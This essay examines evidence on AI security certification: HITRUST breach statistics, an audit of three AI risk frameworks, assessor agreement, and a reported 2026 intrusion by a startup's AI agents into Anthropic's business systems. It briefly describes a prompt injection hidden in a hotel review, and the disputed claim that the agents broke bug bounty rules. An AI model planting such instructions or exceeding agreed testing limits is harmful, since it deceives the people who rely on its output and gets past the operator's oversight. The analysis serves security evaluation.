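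Selection is another problem, because certified firms may already have been more careful before they applied. Suppose careful firms each have a 1% chance of a breach and careless firms each have a 10% chance. If all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones apply, the expected breach rate among certified firms will be a tenth of the rate among the others, even if the assessment changes nothing at any firm.

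A certificate that only identifies careful firms may still be useful to a customer choosing a supplier, even if it doesn't improve those firms' security. But a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know whether it causes improvement, because compulsion would also bring in careless firms.

HITRUST acknowledges that no central record of breaches exists, but argues that such a large difference suggests certification materially reduces the risk. It has two further pieces of evidence. One is that none of the 50 largest breaches added to the US government's healthcare breach portal in 2025 happened in a HITRUST-certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how common such environments are in healthcare, which HITRUST doesn't report. If they made up 2% of the environments at risk, and certification had no effect, there would still be about a 36%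 chance of finding none among the top 50. At 6%, the chance would be below 5%, and the result would be fairly good evidence that certified environments have fewer large breaches. The portal also received 660 smaller breaches that year, and HITRUST doesn't report how many involved certified environments.

Returning HITRUST customers needed fewer corrective action plans in 2025 than customers overall. The average was 2.6 for returning i1 customers, compared with 5.2 for all i1 customers, and 6.4 for returning r2 customers, compared with 7.2 for all r2 customers. This supports HITRUST's view that organisations fix problems because of the assessment, although firms that found the first assessment hard may also have been less likely to return.

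HITRUST could test its claim better than anyone else, since it holds both the scores and the breach reports. It could compare firms that narrowly passed with firms that narrowly failed, which should be alike in most other ways. But few firms score close to the pass mark of 83. In 2025 the average score was 99.57 for the e1 and 98.55 for the i1. Because HITRUST averages scores, a firm can pass with zeros on some requirements, but these figures suggest that applicants rarely do so, at least on the general requirements. A more practical study would follow organisations from before their first assessment and compare them with others that had applied but not yet started.

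### No separate figure for AI certificates

HITRUST's report contains no breach rate for environments with the AI certificate. In a brochure promoting that certificate, HITRUST states that 99.4% of certified environments reported no breaches over two years, but this figure covers its certified environments in general. The AI certificate began only in November 2024, so it can have had little or no effect on the figure.

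The nearest AI figure measures how many attack techniques a certification's requirements address. TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* reports that HITRUST reviewed 259 breaches and nearly 400,000 indicators of attack techniques in the first quarter of 2026, and found that the AI certification covered over 97% of the AI attack techniques observed. HITRUST counts a technique as covered if it has linked at least one requirement to it, which is much less than stopping it. In the e1, for example, HITRUST credits a single requirement, on formally authorising access privileges, with covering 37.5% of ordinary attack techniques. The requirement is useful, but no one would expect it to stop more than a third of attacks on its own.

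A breach count may be a poor measure of AI attacks. If a hidden instruction in a hotel review distorted the review vendor's report, no personal data would leave the company, notification laws would probably not apply, and the vendor might never discover the attack. HITRUST would still count the vendor's environment as breach-free, although prompt injection is on HITRUST's threat register.

### An audit of three AI frameworks

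Another approach is to ask whether the documents behind the schemes would protect anyone who followed them exactly. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined three: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). None of them is a certification scheme, and the researchers acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were written for other purposes, but they argue that organisations use them as security guides anyway. Some lawmakers have also given such frameworks legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, until the state replaced the law in 2026 (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026).

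Five researchers read the documents line by line. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, and found 136 in all. One example is NIST's phrase "acceptable limits", which the framework leaves undefined. They then rated each concern:

risk score = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)

A concern that they judged likely (4) and critical (3) would score 12 out of a possible 20.

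The result that has attracted most attention is the "compliance-security gap", which the abstract presents as the share of risks that each document leaves unaddressed. The formula calculates something else:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns found

Every concern on the list is already a fault in the document, so the gap is the share of faults that are serious. A framework with two faults, both serious, would have a gap of 100%. It would look worse than a framework with 100 faults, 50 of them serious, which would have a gap of 50%.

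The published percentages also don't match the ratings given elsewhere in the paper:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

Madhavan and colleagues classify risk using both a matrix and numerical cut-offs, which may explain the mismatch. By the counts, however, the three documents are nearly identical, and the ICO toolkit does not have the much larger gap attributed to it. The paper's discussion gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

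Two more of the measures have similar problems. One is the average share of the total risk per root cause, which the paper reports as 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two. The shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes, which was three for ALTAI (1/3) and four for each of the others (1/4). The other measure is meant to show exposure to attack. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces all three published values (0.51, 0.29 and 0.30), so in practice it shows how concentrated the concerns are in one cause. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause.

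The list of concerns is more useful than the scores. Four industry experts reviewed a sample of the findings, mostly the more serious ones, and rejected a few. A finding stood only if at least three of them agreed with it. But the method can't detect threats that all five researchers overlooked, and the paper illustrates its findings partly with cases that have little to do with attackers, such as a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. A long document also has more sentences to criticise, so NIST's 78 concerns don't show that its framework is the least secure of the three.

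The claims have become stronger in retelling. In slides for a July 2025 workshop, Madhavan and colleagues said that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems. In the paper, the number 55 refers to an increase in incidents recorded in a public database that year, with no mention of whether the systems involved were compliant.

Later comparisons mostly agree that the frameworks leave much unspecified. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act require organisations to assess risk without prescribing how. It also finds that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks a mature library of controls linked to particular AI threats. This adds to the doubt about the Cloud Security Alliance's mapping, which found only five of the Alliance's 247 controls entirely missing from that standard. *A Deterministic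 and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates the NIST framework as highly dependent on the assessor. That rating is a judgement, not a measurement of how often assessors disagree. Both papers also propose an alternative method, which is an incentive to stress the weaknesses of existing ones.

Comparisons of technical controls are scarcer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which compared several frameworks itself, noted this gap in the literature. A pass mark is supposed to establish what counts as adequate protection, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, lists that among the basic questions that standards have to address.

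### Do mappers and assessors agree?

The audit contains one good measurement of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Madhavan and colleagues found values from 0.84 to 0.90, so trained people reading the same text can largely agree on whether it contains a security concern. The alpha values don't cover the ratings of probability and severity, which the team settled by discussion.

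Correcting for chance is especially important for crosswalks, because most pairs of items have no connection. Suppose two people compare 100 requirements in one document with 100 in another, and each marks 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs at random. They will agree on about 98% of the pairs, but almost entirely because both left them blank, and they will have only about one link in common. A claim that a language model produces crosswalks with 98% accuracy would therefore mean little by itself. A fairer test would have two human teams choose links independently, then count how many of those links the model also finds and how many extra ones it adds. HITRUST gave no such figures for its AI mapping tools.

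Published mappings of defences to attacks differ in places. For example, MITRE, NIST and ETSI disagree about which attacks a query limit addresses. How many attacks an applicant appears to cover therefore depends on which mapping the scheme adopted.

Scores can depend on the assessor in the same way. HITRUST's threat modelling requirement has seven elements. If one assessor accepts five of them as implemented and another accepts four, the first awards 75 for implementation and the second 50. Over 44 requirements, a single disagreement like this moves the average by only about 0.6 points, and accidental errors in both directions tend to cancel out. But an assessor who always chose the higher rating in doubtful cases could raise a weak applicant's score above the pass mark.

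HITRUST reports that in 2025 it returned 14.2% of assessors' submissions at check-in because of possible quality problems. Its analysts raised an average of 15.8 queries per r2 assessment, and these assessments averaged 387 requirements. Nearly a third of all queries were about what to include in the assessment, with about 16% concerning requirements that the assessor had marked as not applicable and 15% concerning the scope.

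The share of assessments with problems serious enough to trigger HITRUST's escalated review fell from 11.8% in 2021 to 0.9% in 2025. HITRUST attributes this to its improved quality processes. That is plausible, since software now runs more than 220 checks on each submission, but the share would also fall if analysts became more lenient. HITRUST partly guards against this by having a separate team repeat a sample of the analysts' reviews, and in 2025 that team found no quality concerns in 93% of the sample. A stronger test would have two assessment firms score the same applicant without seeing each other's results.

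### Vulnerabilities found after certification

Even a reliable assessment describes a product only as it was on the day it was assessed. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic have measured part of what happens afterward to products with Common Criteria certificates and to cryptographic modules validated under the US standard FIPS 140. Zorz (2026) interviewed one of them, Mariia Bakhtina, in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. In the team's 2024 analysis, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities they matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after the certification date.

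This is good evidence that buyers need to keep checking products after reading their certificates, but weaker evidence about the quality of the evaluations. If researchers found flaws in a product at a steady rate over ten years, and the product received its certificate at the end of the fourth year, six in ten of the flaws would appear afterwards however good the laboratory was. A flaw that becomes public after certification may have been there during the evaluation, or an update may have introduced it. To judge whether certified products are safer, the team would have to compare them with similar uncertified products.

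Bakhtina's advice on reading a certificate is at least as useful as the statistic. A FIPS 140 certificate, for example, covers the cryptographic module but not the application around it. Bakhtina advises a buyer who has an hour to check the exact product and version, the assurance level, the configuration the laboratory evaluated, and anything the vendor declared out of scope. The certificate can't show whether it is still active, so the buyer has to look that up separately.

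### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited flaws in business software from other companies, according to *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

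This incident isn't evidence for or against any certification scheme unless the scope of the certificates and the auditors' findings are known. Anthropic had posted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry by October 2025, but that standard concerns the management of AI, and it is unclear whether this or any other certificate covered the systems that Cathedral's agents reached.

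Some certificates don't cover all of a firm's service providers. Among firms with service providers in scope, 13.9% of e1 holders and 16.9% of i1 holders used HITRUST's option to exclude at least one. A customer of one of those firms could see a valid certificate and still have no assurance about the excluded provider's software, through which an attacker might enter.

### Who will do the assessing?

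Certification depends on having enough assessors who can judge AI security and whom applicants will allow to examine their systems closely. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessment firms were a relatively small part of that market and faced "numerous barriers".

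The department thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. That implies growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so most of the people doing this work in 2035 would be new to it. A shortage of experienced assessors would matter most for open-ended requirements such as ETSI's duty to withstand adversarial attacks, because the result depends on what the assessor knows about current attacks.

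Existing credentials only partly fill the gap. People with HITRUST's practitioner credential worked over 85% of assessment hours in 2025, above the required half, but the credential certifies knowledge of HITRUST's framework and methods. Someone could hold it without having tried to copy a model or get an instruction past an input filter.

Skilled assessors also need access. To check a query limit properly, they need permission to try to exceed it from several accounts and to see the provider's logs. A provider may reasonably worry about exposing customers' data or the model itself, but a settings page alone is little better as evidence than the provider's own description.

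The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so later ministers may have other plans for it. Technical work has continued, including the National Physical Laboratory's call for evidence on AI testing.
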